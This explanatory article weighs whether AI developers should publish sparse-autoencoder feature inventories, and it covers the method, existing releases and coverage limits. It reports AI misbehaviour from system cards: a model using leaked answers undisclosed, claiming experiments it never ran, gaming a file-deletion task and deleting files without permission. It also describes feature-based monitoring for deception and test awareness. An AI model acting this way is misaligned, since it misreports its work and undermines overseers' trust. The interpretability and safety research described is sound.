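# Published feature inventories as a transparency disclosure for frontier AI models

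## What is a feature inventory, and how would it differ from a model card?

A feature inventory is a published catalogue of the concepts researchers can identify inside an AI model. Each entry describes one feature, a direction in the model's internal numbers that becomes active when a particular subject or situation appears in the text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in a piece of code or a person's wish to be left alone. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the larger model's internal numbers. Several groups have put inventories online, mostly for small or freely downloadable models. Frontier models, the most capable commercial models, come with a different document, the model card or system card, in which the developer describes its tests of the model and the risks it found. Whether developers should also publish an inventory depends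 first on what outsiders could learn from it that they can't learn from a card.

### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short standard document to accompany a trained model. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, describes it as one of the earliest attempts to document all the details about a model, including test results. The 2019 template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Developers of general-purpose models have since each created their own structure for these, and the documents have grown much longer. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages, which total about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

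Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. A few paragraphs near the front cover training data, data workers and usage rules. Nearly everything else is test results in seven areas: the catastrophic risks covered by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, cybersecurity, the handling of harmful requests, the safety of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), alignment, model welfare and capabilities. Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but have different safeguards. One can therefore refuse a request that the other answers, so the card has to note which configuration each test used.

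Almost all of these results describe behaviour. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solution was already in the files, and the model used the leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. In another, two investigator models ran roughly 4,100 simulated investigations of it, which Anthropic scored for deception, recklessness and dozens of other traits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mostly reports behaviour. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI also warns against comparing the scores with those in earlier cards.

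The developer chooses the tests and runs most of them. Anthropic says that it ran most of its evaluations in-house and that outside evaluators added some. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's previous card with four older ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test frameworks, proprietary methods or very large computing budgets, and that such practices are common across the industry. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which applies a common reporting format to 101,843 results on 5,816 models, notes that readers cannot reliably tell what a report omits. Nor can they learn from a card about tests that the developer never ran.

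### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for that token in its context. Later layers must get everything the model has computed about the text so far from these activations, so activations are the natural place to look for what a model represents.

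Reading a model's internal numbers one at a time does not work, because most of the units that produce them respond to several unrelated things. These units are called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

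A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A concept is then a direction in the space of possible activations and need not line up with any single neuron. This works because concepts are sparse, meaning that any one sentence involves only a few of the many the model has learned, so two concepts that share neurons seldom interfere with each other. It also helps that a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions.

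Bricken and colleagues tried the simpler approach of training models whose neurons are readable from the start, but gave it up. They explain the failure with the example of a model that has one on/off neuron and faces four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that token correctly and has to guess among three in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, because the model predicts better with it.

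### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder leaves the model as it is and tries to recover the directions afterwards. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the method down compactly. Call the activation h. An encoder turns it into a second list,

z = f(h),

with one number for each feature in the dictionary. The dictionary usually has far more features than h has numbers, but nearly all the entries of z are zero for any given token. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few that remain:

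ĥ = b + Dz.

Here b is a fixed offset, and each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Multiplying D by z adds up the active features' directions, each in the amount that z specifies. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary misses. The second is a sparsity penalty. In the simplest version, Ω(z) is the sum of the numbers in z, and λ sets the weight of that sum relative to the reconstruction error.

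Suppose a model has only two neurons but represents three concepts: bridges with the direction (1, 0), opera with (0, 1) and San Francisco with (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for bridges and San Francisco, and the second for opera and San Francisco, so neither has a single meaning. For a token with the activation h = (2.2, 1.6), an encoder could compute 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1 for bridges, 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 for San Francisco and 1.6 − 2.2 = −0.6 for opera. A standard step called a ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, so opera gets 0. With b set to zero, the decoder adds one times the bridge direction and two times the San Francisco direction, (1, 0) + (1.2, 1.6), and recovers (2.2, 1.6) exactly.

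There are other ways to write the same activation, and the loss decides among them:

| Features used | Numbers in z (bridge, opera, San Francisco) | Squared error | Sum of z | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and opera | 2.2, 1.6, 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 7.60 |
| Bridge and San Francisco | 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 6.00 |
| San Francisco only | 0, 0, 2.6 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.90 | 5.84 |

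Two of the three descriptions reproduce the activation perfectly. The pair (2.2, 1.6) doesn't show whether the text was about a bridge in San Francisco or an opera about a bridge, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. With a heavier penalty, the description with the lowest loss leaves out the bridge altogether and accepts an error. A dictionary therefore reflects both the model and the settings its makers chose, even at full scale.

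In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Their training penalty multiplies each feature's number by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the numbers and lengthening the directions to match.

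### From a feature to a catalogue entry

After training, a feature is only a set of numbers, one column of D and the matching row of the encoder, with no name attached. To make a readable entry, researchers run a large body of text through the model and keep the passages on which the feature responds most strongly, called its activating examples. Another language model then reads these passages and writes a label. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts searchable catalogues, has used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for many of its labels. In one of its newer methods, the labelling model receives 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output words that the feature promotes most.

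Entries usually also give the share of all tokens on which the feature fires and a list of the tokens it makes more or less likely as the model's next output. Researchers estimate this list by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's internal numbers into predictions. The list is a useful cross-check on the feature's label because the autoencoder learns from activations alone, without information about the model's later output. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in their small model. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The tokens the feature promotes most also support the label, since they are largely Arabic characters and the fragments that the model uses to spell them.

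The best-known feature of any model is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes it as a specific combination of neurons that activates on a mention or a picture of the bridge. Set out as a catalogue entry, the evidence that Templeton and colleagues give for it looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 34M/31164353 (number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of 34 million) |
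| Place in the model | Middle layer |
| Label | Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Strongest examples | "to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset"; "the Golden Gate bridge was protected at all times" |
| Weaker examples | Related tourist attractions, similar bridges, other monuments |
| Other languages | Strongest feature, by average activation, on the opening of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek |
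| Score for the label | Strong activations all highly consistent with the label |
| Neighbouring features | Alcatraz and the Presidio; further off, Lake Tahoe and Yosemite |
| Effect of steering | At ten times its maximum activation, the model identifies itself as the bridge |

Another model, Claude 3 Opus, produced the score by rating about 1,000 activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Steering means adding or removing a feature while the model runs. Unlike examples, it can show whether the feature affects what the model writes or merely accompanies certain texts.

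A simpler entry on Neuronpedia illustrates the two statistics better. It describes a feature of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that fires on 0.012% of tokens, or about one in 8,300. The passages that activate it most strongly mention a golden ticket, a golden rule and a golden visa. The words it promotes include "calf", "parachute" and "blond". One of the entry's two machine-written labels refers to the "golden gate", although none of the displayed passages mentions a gate. Labels can also mislead in less obvious ways. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that by Anthropic's own scoring, the median text that activates the Golden Gate feature at all has nothing to do with the bridge. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a feature's description as a hypothesis.

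### Four levels of release

A developer could call anything from a list of feature names to a working tool an inventory. There is no accepted scale for distinguishing these, so this reference uses its own. Each level includes everything in the levels before it.

1. Labels only. An outsider learns that the dictionary has a feature that someone, or some model, has called "Golden Gate Bridge".
2. Labels with examples and statistics. This is roughly the entry in the table above. A reader can judge whether the passages fit the label, but has to take the developer's word that they are the right passages.
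3. The dictionary's weights: the encoder, the offset b and the matrix D. An outsider can now calculate how close any two features lie, and so find that Alcatraz is a neighbour of the Golden Gate Bridge without relying on the developer to point it out. The encoder still needs an activation to work on, and only the model can supply one.
4. The dictionary plus the means to run the model and read its activations. An outsider can submit new text, see which features fire, measure the reconstruction error and try steering.

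For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, levels 3 and 4 are nearly equivalent, because whoever has the dictionary can compute the activations. A closed model is available only through the developer's service, which returns text but not activations. Level 4 would therefore require either a new kind of service or structured access, in which approved outsiders examine the model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy.

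### What a catalogue could add to a card

A model card is organized around the developer's list of tests, whereas an inventory lists whatever features the autoencoder extracted from the model while it processed a large sample of text. Most of those features have no connection with any test. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for backdoors in code, deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. The strongest reason to want an inventory is that a reader with a worry the card does not address could search for it there and, at level 2, read the passages behind each result.

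The mix of features in a catalogue can also be informative. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for Google's open-weight Gemma models. Many of the features concerned programming, which probably reflects the training data. Developers of closed models tend to describe their data in far vaguer terms. Anthropic, for example, calls its own a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. An inventory would also describe the weights rather than the product, so one inventory would cover both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, however much their safeguards differ.

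A feature, however, shows only that a model represents something, not what the model does with it. Any system that can summarise a spy novel needs some representation of deception. Templeton and colleagues themselves distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. The figure of 70.1% for leaked answers could not have come from a list of features, because measuring it required giving the model the tasks and counting the results. An inventory therefore looks like a poor substitute for a model card, and the case for publishing one has to rest on what it adds to the card.

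The most telling evidence so far comes from using features and behaviour together. In its 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It looked for features that matched a list of concepts drawn up in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and added other features that had stood out during its investigations. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those on which one of the features reached the top 1% relative to a reference set. In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do it and emptied them instead. While it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Emptying the files produced a valid solution to the task, so a test that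 scored only the result would have passed it.

For episodes like this one, the card shows the feature's strongest examples and the words it promotes. These are level 2 entries, but the card includes only a handful, and readers cannot browse the rest of the dictionary. The discovery required level 4 access (transcripts, activations and a running model), which only Anthropic had.

A developer can also examine its model's internals without a dictionary. In September 2026, Anthropic examined flagged transcripts from Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes a single activation in ordinary sentences. In one coding session, the model wrote that its new strategy had won "in my runs", although it had run nothing, and the descriptions of the activations at those words referred to an invented experiment. Such a tool has no fixed set of features, so a developer that relies on it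 has no inventory to publish unless it also trains a dictionary.

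## What have developers already published?

Google and Alibaba have published dictionaries for their own open-weight models, and anyone can download the dictionaries and the models. Outside groups have made dictionaries for open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI and others. For closed models, Anthropic and OpenAI put partial catalogues online in 2024 alongside research papers. The fullest example since then is a section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which shows a small number of features chosen to illustrate particular findings.

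### Dictionaries for open-weight models

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of dictionaries that Google trained on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team trained dictionaries at three points in every layer of every model: the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, the block of neurons that processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both steps add their results.

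Each point has dictionaries with about 16,000 and about 256,000 features, each in a sparser and a denser version. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so this basic grid comes to 62 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 744 dictionaries. Google added more at four layers, some with a million features. It also trained every dictionary further on conversations to adapt it to the instruction-tuned version of the model, which is the one people chat with. No single dictionary is *the* feature inventory of Gemma 3, so a developer that promised to publish an inventory would have to specify the layer, the point within the layer, the size and the sparsity.

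The sparsity matters more than it may seem. Instead of the sum of the numbers in z, McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active features, and they push that number towards a target that they set beforehand. If L features are active on a token and the target is L*, the penalty is

λ (2 / L*) (L − L*)².

With a target of 10, a token that activates 20 features adds 20λ to the loss, and a token that activates exactly 10 adds nothing. Google's targets range from 10 to 150. Two dictionaries for the same layer can therefore break the same sentence into very different numbers of concepts because their trainers chose different targets, even though Gemma's activations are the same.

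The release also includes transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder uses a few features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Transcoders offer more than a catalogue of concepts because researchers can use them to trace how features in one layer give rise to features in a later one. For the two smallest models, Google also trained transcoders that span all the layers.

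Google offers all this for research. McDougall and colleagues hope it will help others study complex and potentially harmful behaviour, and they chose a licence that lets anyone reuse the weights with attribution. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a short public page about the project, mentions hallucinations, biases, manipulation and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) as safety problems that researchers could investigate. Google presents the release as a set of tools for examining Gemma, so outsiders who want to know whether the model is safe still have to examine it themselves.

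Alibaba followed in May 2026 with Qwen-Scope, which consists of 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for seven of its Qwen models.

Companies other than the developer can also make dictionaries for an open-weight model. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in January 2025, introduced dictionaries for two of Meta's models. The same dictionaries ran Goodfire's commercial product, Ember, which let customers find features and use them to control a model. Goodfire hoped the release would speed up research, and it invited companies that wanted similar work on their own models to get in touch. Its tests reflect this commercial purpose. Besides taking the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction, Goodfire steered the models towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the results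 from 0 to 10.

Goodfire's release is much narrower than Google's. It covers only one layer of each model, layer 19 of 32 in the smaller and layer 50 of 80 in the larger. On average, 91 features are active per token in the smaller model's dictionary and 121 in the larger model's. Google also had an advantage as the developer, because it could train its dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data. Goodfire had trained its earlier Llama dictionary on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Outside groups have to choose their own text unless the developer publishes the training data. That choice matters because a dictionary can only include features that the text activates often enough.

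### Neuronpedia

A downloaded dictionary is a file of numbers without labels or examples. Neuronpedia turns many such files into pages people can read. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their labels, or enter text to see which features respond. For many models, they can also try steering. This gives people who can't program much of what level 4 offers, for models that would otherwise require powerful hardware and some expertise.

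Much of the work on the site's list of releases in late November 2026 comes from people outside the companies that developed the models. The list includes two generations of Gemma Scope from Google and Qwen-Scope from Alibaba. But the dictionaries for Gemma 4, Google's newer open-weight family, are credited to one researcher, David Chanin, who also contributed sets for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. Andy Arditi made the dictionaries for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai made them for Llama 3.1 8B and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

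Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders build an inventory even if the developer never does, but coverage depends on who takes an interest. Gemma 3 has dictionaries for every layer because Google paid for them, while the much larger Llama model that Goodfire studied has a dictionary for only one layer.

### The two browsers of 2024

The first catalogues for commercial models accompanied research papers. In May 2024, Anthropic published a browser for part of the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Entries like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge come from this browser. Readers could explore a feature's examples and neighbours, but Anthropic did not release the dictionaries' weights.

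OpenAI did something similar a few weeks later. Its researchers had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and they put a viewer online where readers could browse examples for some of the features. They released weights only for dictionaries of GPT-2 Small, a model anyone could already download. Neuronpedia now hosts one of those dictionaries.

Both browsers reach level 2 for the features they include, but they are partial. A reader who searches for a feature about blackmail, for example, and finds none can't tell whether the model lacks the concept, the dictionary missed it or the company left it out of the browser. Both companies published their browsers to show that the method works on large models, and a selection of good examples is enough for that. Publishing only a selection would be a serious defect in a safety disclosure, because the reader is looking for the entries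 that a developer might prefer to omit.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of features in a safety document. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The card's section on the model's internals is 32 pages long.

Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The researchers' list of concepts included deception, awareness of being tested, distress, and reward hacking (earning credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend). To find matching features, they used an automated system to generate many contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ in whether a concept is present. A feature that responds to the texts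 with the concept but not to those without it is a candidate for that concept.

The researchers flagged the training transcripts on which a feature reached the top 1%, and a system built on Claude sorted them into groups. Anthropic discarded the groups in which a feature had fired for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. It then filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst of them.

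The later steps are essential because a threshold of this kind flags many innocent transcripts. If Anthropic had monitored 50 features that fired independently, each with a threshold that 1% of ordinary transcripts exceed, then about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would have exceeded at least one threshold. A flag alone is weak evidence, and it became useful only because the researchers could check the transcript to see what the model had been doing.

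Anthropic describes three of the many flagged episodes and shows four features from them: the feature for guilt and shame, "strategic manipulation", "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass". This was the first time it had applied the method at such a scale. It sometimes fixed the training problems it found through the features, but it never used the features' values as a training signal. The monitoring was mainly a tool for Anthropic's own engineers, and the published entries are a by-product.

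The card also reports features in its case studies of sessions in which the model pursued its task too aggressively. In one, features for security risks and unsafe code were active alongside features for persisting after failure, changing approach and finding a reward (this last one responds to phrases like "jackpot"). Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. The features show that both kinds of concept were present, but not how the model weighed them.

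In another session, the model came across an answer that it had instructions not to look up, and then used it. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search query that turned up the answer, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes the earlier inactivity as a sign that the model found the answer by accident. That is a reasonable reading, but it assumes that the dictionary contains a feature that would have been active if the model had acted on purpose. A reader who sees only a few of the dictionary's entries cannot check whether it does.

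Anthropic also tested what some of the features do. Strongly amplifying one labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the model's unsafe behaviour because the model called the task unsafe and declined to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the behaviour, but because the model no longer considered the unsafe action and went about the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, while stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. At low strength it mostly makes the model consider the action, while at high strength the disapproval has the stronger effect.

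The steering tests suggest that the "unsafe and risky code" feature can be part of what makes the model stop. A reader who found it in a catalogue, with a page of fitting examples, would naturally see it only as a warning sign. Level 2 entries would not show its role in stopping the model, which only someone able to run the model could have discovered.

The dictionary was also only one of several tools. When Anthropic looked for internal causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, it tested features alongside vectors for emotions and personality traits. Researchers obtain these vectors without a sparse autoencoder, by comparing activations on texts written to express a particular emotion or character. The three groups that reliably changed the model's behaviour were all emotion or personality vectors. Steering towards calm and relaxed states led to more destructive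 actions and less deliberation, while steering towards frustration or caution led to fewer destructive actions. An inventory of the dictionary's features would not contain any of these vectors.

The same is true of the card's figures on the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic obtained them mainly from an activation verbalizer, a model that is trained to describe activations in sentences and can invent details. By this measure, 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits showed awareness of being tested, and in most of these cases the model didn't mention it. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic, the figure was roughly 0.3%.

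Anthropic reports that it analysed various early versions of Mythos Preview, so the behaviour in its examples may not be representative of the released version. It also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so much that it had trouble explaining changes in behaviour by changes in features. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained them better. An inventory made from an early version could therefore have accurate labels and examples but still mislead readers about what the features do in the released model. For a disclosure, the developer would at least need to name the version it analysed, and preferably repeat the main steering tests on the final one.

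### What later system cards disclose

Anthropic kept the practice and used the same monitoring method for its next major model, Claude Opus 4.7. But its cards had changed form by the autumn. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put about four pages on internals in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment, and used internal evidence mainly to check the behavioural tests. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and its internals can reveal that recognition even when its answers don't.

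The November card for the next version has a white-box section in the same place, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also scored some of its internal evidence. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the simulated audits, and a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence points to a particular state. A rating of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% of Mythos 5.1's.

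These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post on LessWrong. cheema finds the wording of the results confusing and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The second complaint matters more, because readers need that estimate to decide how far to discount the behavioural tests.

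Readers can compare a score across models more easily than a list of features, but they can't recompute it because they have neither the activations nor the investigator's tools. As with the other test results in a system card, they see the developer's conclusion and have to trust the measurement behind it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same autumn, consists mostly of behavioural results.

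### Open models get catalogues, closed models get excerpts

| Model | Who made the dictionary | What outsiders can get | Level | Published with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, five sizes | Google, the model's developer | Dictionaries for all layers | 4 | Technical paper |
| Qwen, seven models | Alibaba, the model's developer | 14 groups of dictionaries | 4 | Technical paper |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | Goodfire, an outside company | One dictionary for each model | 4 | Company announcement |
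| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic, the model's developer | Browser for some features | 2, in part | Research paper |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, the model's developer | Viewer for some features | 2, in part | Research paper |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, the model's developer | A small number of entries | 2, for those entries | System card |

Every release at level 4 concerns an open-weight model. Neuronpedia's list of more than 40 models fits this pattern, since it includes no version of Claude or Gemini and no closed GPT model. The list is not complete, and a company could host a catalogue elsewhere, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2024. But Neuronpedia would probably feature a full dictionary for a current commercial model, because its release would be a major event in the field.

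Lack of skill can't explain why open models have more published dictionaries than closed ones, because the same companies study both. Google has published hundreds of dictionaries for Gemma, but Neuronpedia has none for Gemini. Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia and shares several of its own methods there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that the researchers used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. They released the training code and trained versions for popular open models.

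The last column of the table shows that the releases giving outsiders the most access were published as research tools, not as evidence that a model is safe to use. The only entries from a document written to provide such evidence are those for Mythos Preview, where outsiders have the least access and Anthropic chose what to show. No developer in the table has yet published a complete dictionary as part of its account of a model's safety.

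## How much of a model would an inventory cover?

Even if a developer published every feature in its dictionary, the inventory would still omit some of what the model has learned. A dictionary reproduces activations only approximately, and it tends to have no separate feature for rare concepts. A second dictionary for the same model would also contain many features that the first lacks. These gaps matter most when a reader searches the inventory for a dangerous concept and doesn't find it, because the model may still have learned it.

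### Reconstruction error

Researchers measure how much a dictionary misses in two main ways. The first, variance explained, compares the squared reconstruction error with how much the activations vary to begin with:

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over many tokens, and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that does no better than always using the average activation scores 0%.

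The second measure puts the reconstruction into the running model in place of the real activation and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Researchers often rescale the result:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L′ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace it. Zeros usually wreck the model, so even mediocre reconstructions score well. A score of 0.99 can still mean a noticeable decline. If L were 2 and L₀ were 12, the loss at that score would be 2.1, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 10% less probability than before.

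The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% lay outside the catalogue. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 dictionary, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), starts from the hypothesis that a frontier model needs very many features. It found that the error falls as a power law of training compute, so each further reduction takes more compute than the last. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar slowdown for GPT-2. Going from 768 features to 98,304 cut the squared error by 58%, but the last doubling cut it by only 6%.

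Recent scores are much higher. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares three dictionaries of 65,536 features for a middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and all three recover between 0.991 and 0.993 of the loss. But when the researchers used a single feature to decide whether a text contained a given concept, they were right 67% of the time with the standard dictionary and about 81% with the other two. So a reader can't infer from a good reconstruction score that concepts have their own features.

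Variance explained can mislead even more. In many models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have activations with enormous values in one particular direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how that direction can dominate the score. If it accounts for a share w of all the variance, then

unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere).

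Dictionaries reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The second term gets very little weight when w is near 1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 99.9%, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. That unexplained share was at least 12% in the other models for which they report it.

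The same problem affects some published dictionaries. For Google's Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the overall figure. For Alibaba's Qwen-Scope it is about 99 times as large, but the gap almost disappears when Delisle and Tan leave out the most extreme 0.8% or so of activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) explains that Alibaba removed such activations from its training data, so the score without them may be fairer. A developer that publishes a coverage figure would need to state which tokens and directions it includes.

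A dictionary that leaves a third of the variance unexplained may be missing more or less than a third of the model's concepts. The error may contain noise, faint traces of many rare concepts, or structure the method is poorly suited to capture. At least some of it comes from concepts that have no feature in the dictionary. Leask and colleagues found that a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while one of 768 features had no counterpart. On text containing the phrase, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger one.

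### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had features by giving Claude 3 Sonnet short phrases, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five features most active on the last token. A language model labelled these features, and a person judged whether any label specifically indicated the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many, but the test found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million features.

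The researchers then took between 100 and 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Frequency largely predicted which names had a feature. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had roughly 12 million live features, since about 65% of its features never fired in that sample. The 50% threshold for a concept in that dictionary was therefore slightly less than one appearance per 12 million tokens.

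By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, about 80 times as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary had. The rule is approximate. The researchers counted names by searching for words, so uses of the verb "lead" counted as mentions of the metal. They also couldn't tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the dictionary's, because the two were so similar.

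This is a problem for safety, because the most dangerous knowledge is often specialised. News stories and novels often mention biological weapons, and Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary has a feature for them. But a laboratory technique that would help someone make one may appear in only a handful of documents. An inventory would probably confirm that a model represents the topic, as everyone would expect, but omit the detail an attacker would want.

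A model could represent a detail even if the inventory lists no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that several features together can identify something that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. A hazardous procedure could likewise be represented by a combination of ordinary features for solvents, temperatures and laboratory equipment, and no search of the labels would find it.

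A developer could cover a particular field better by training a dictionary on text about it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models, each trained on text from one domain, explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe sampling methods that make rare concepts easier to find. A developer could use such methods to make extra dictionaries for virology or computer security. But someone would have to choose the fields in advance, and much of an inventory's appeal is that it doesn't depend on anyone deciding beforehand which risks to look for.

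### Two dictionaries of the same model

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, and different starting points lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in this random seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and the decoder gave the same match and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

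Dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between runs. Smaller dictionaries on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

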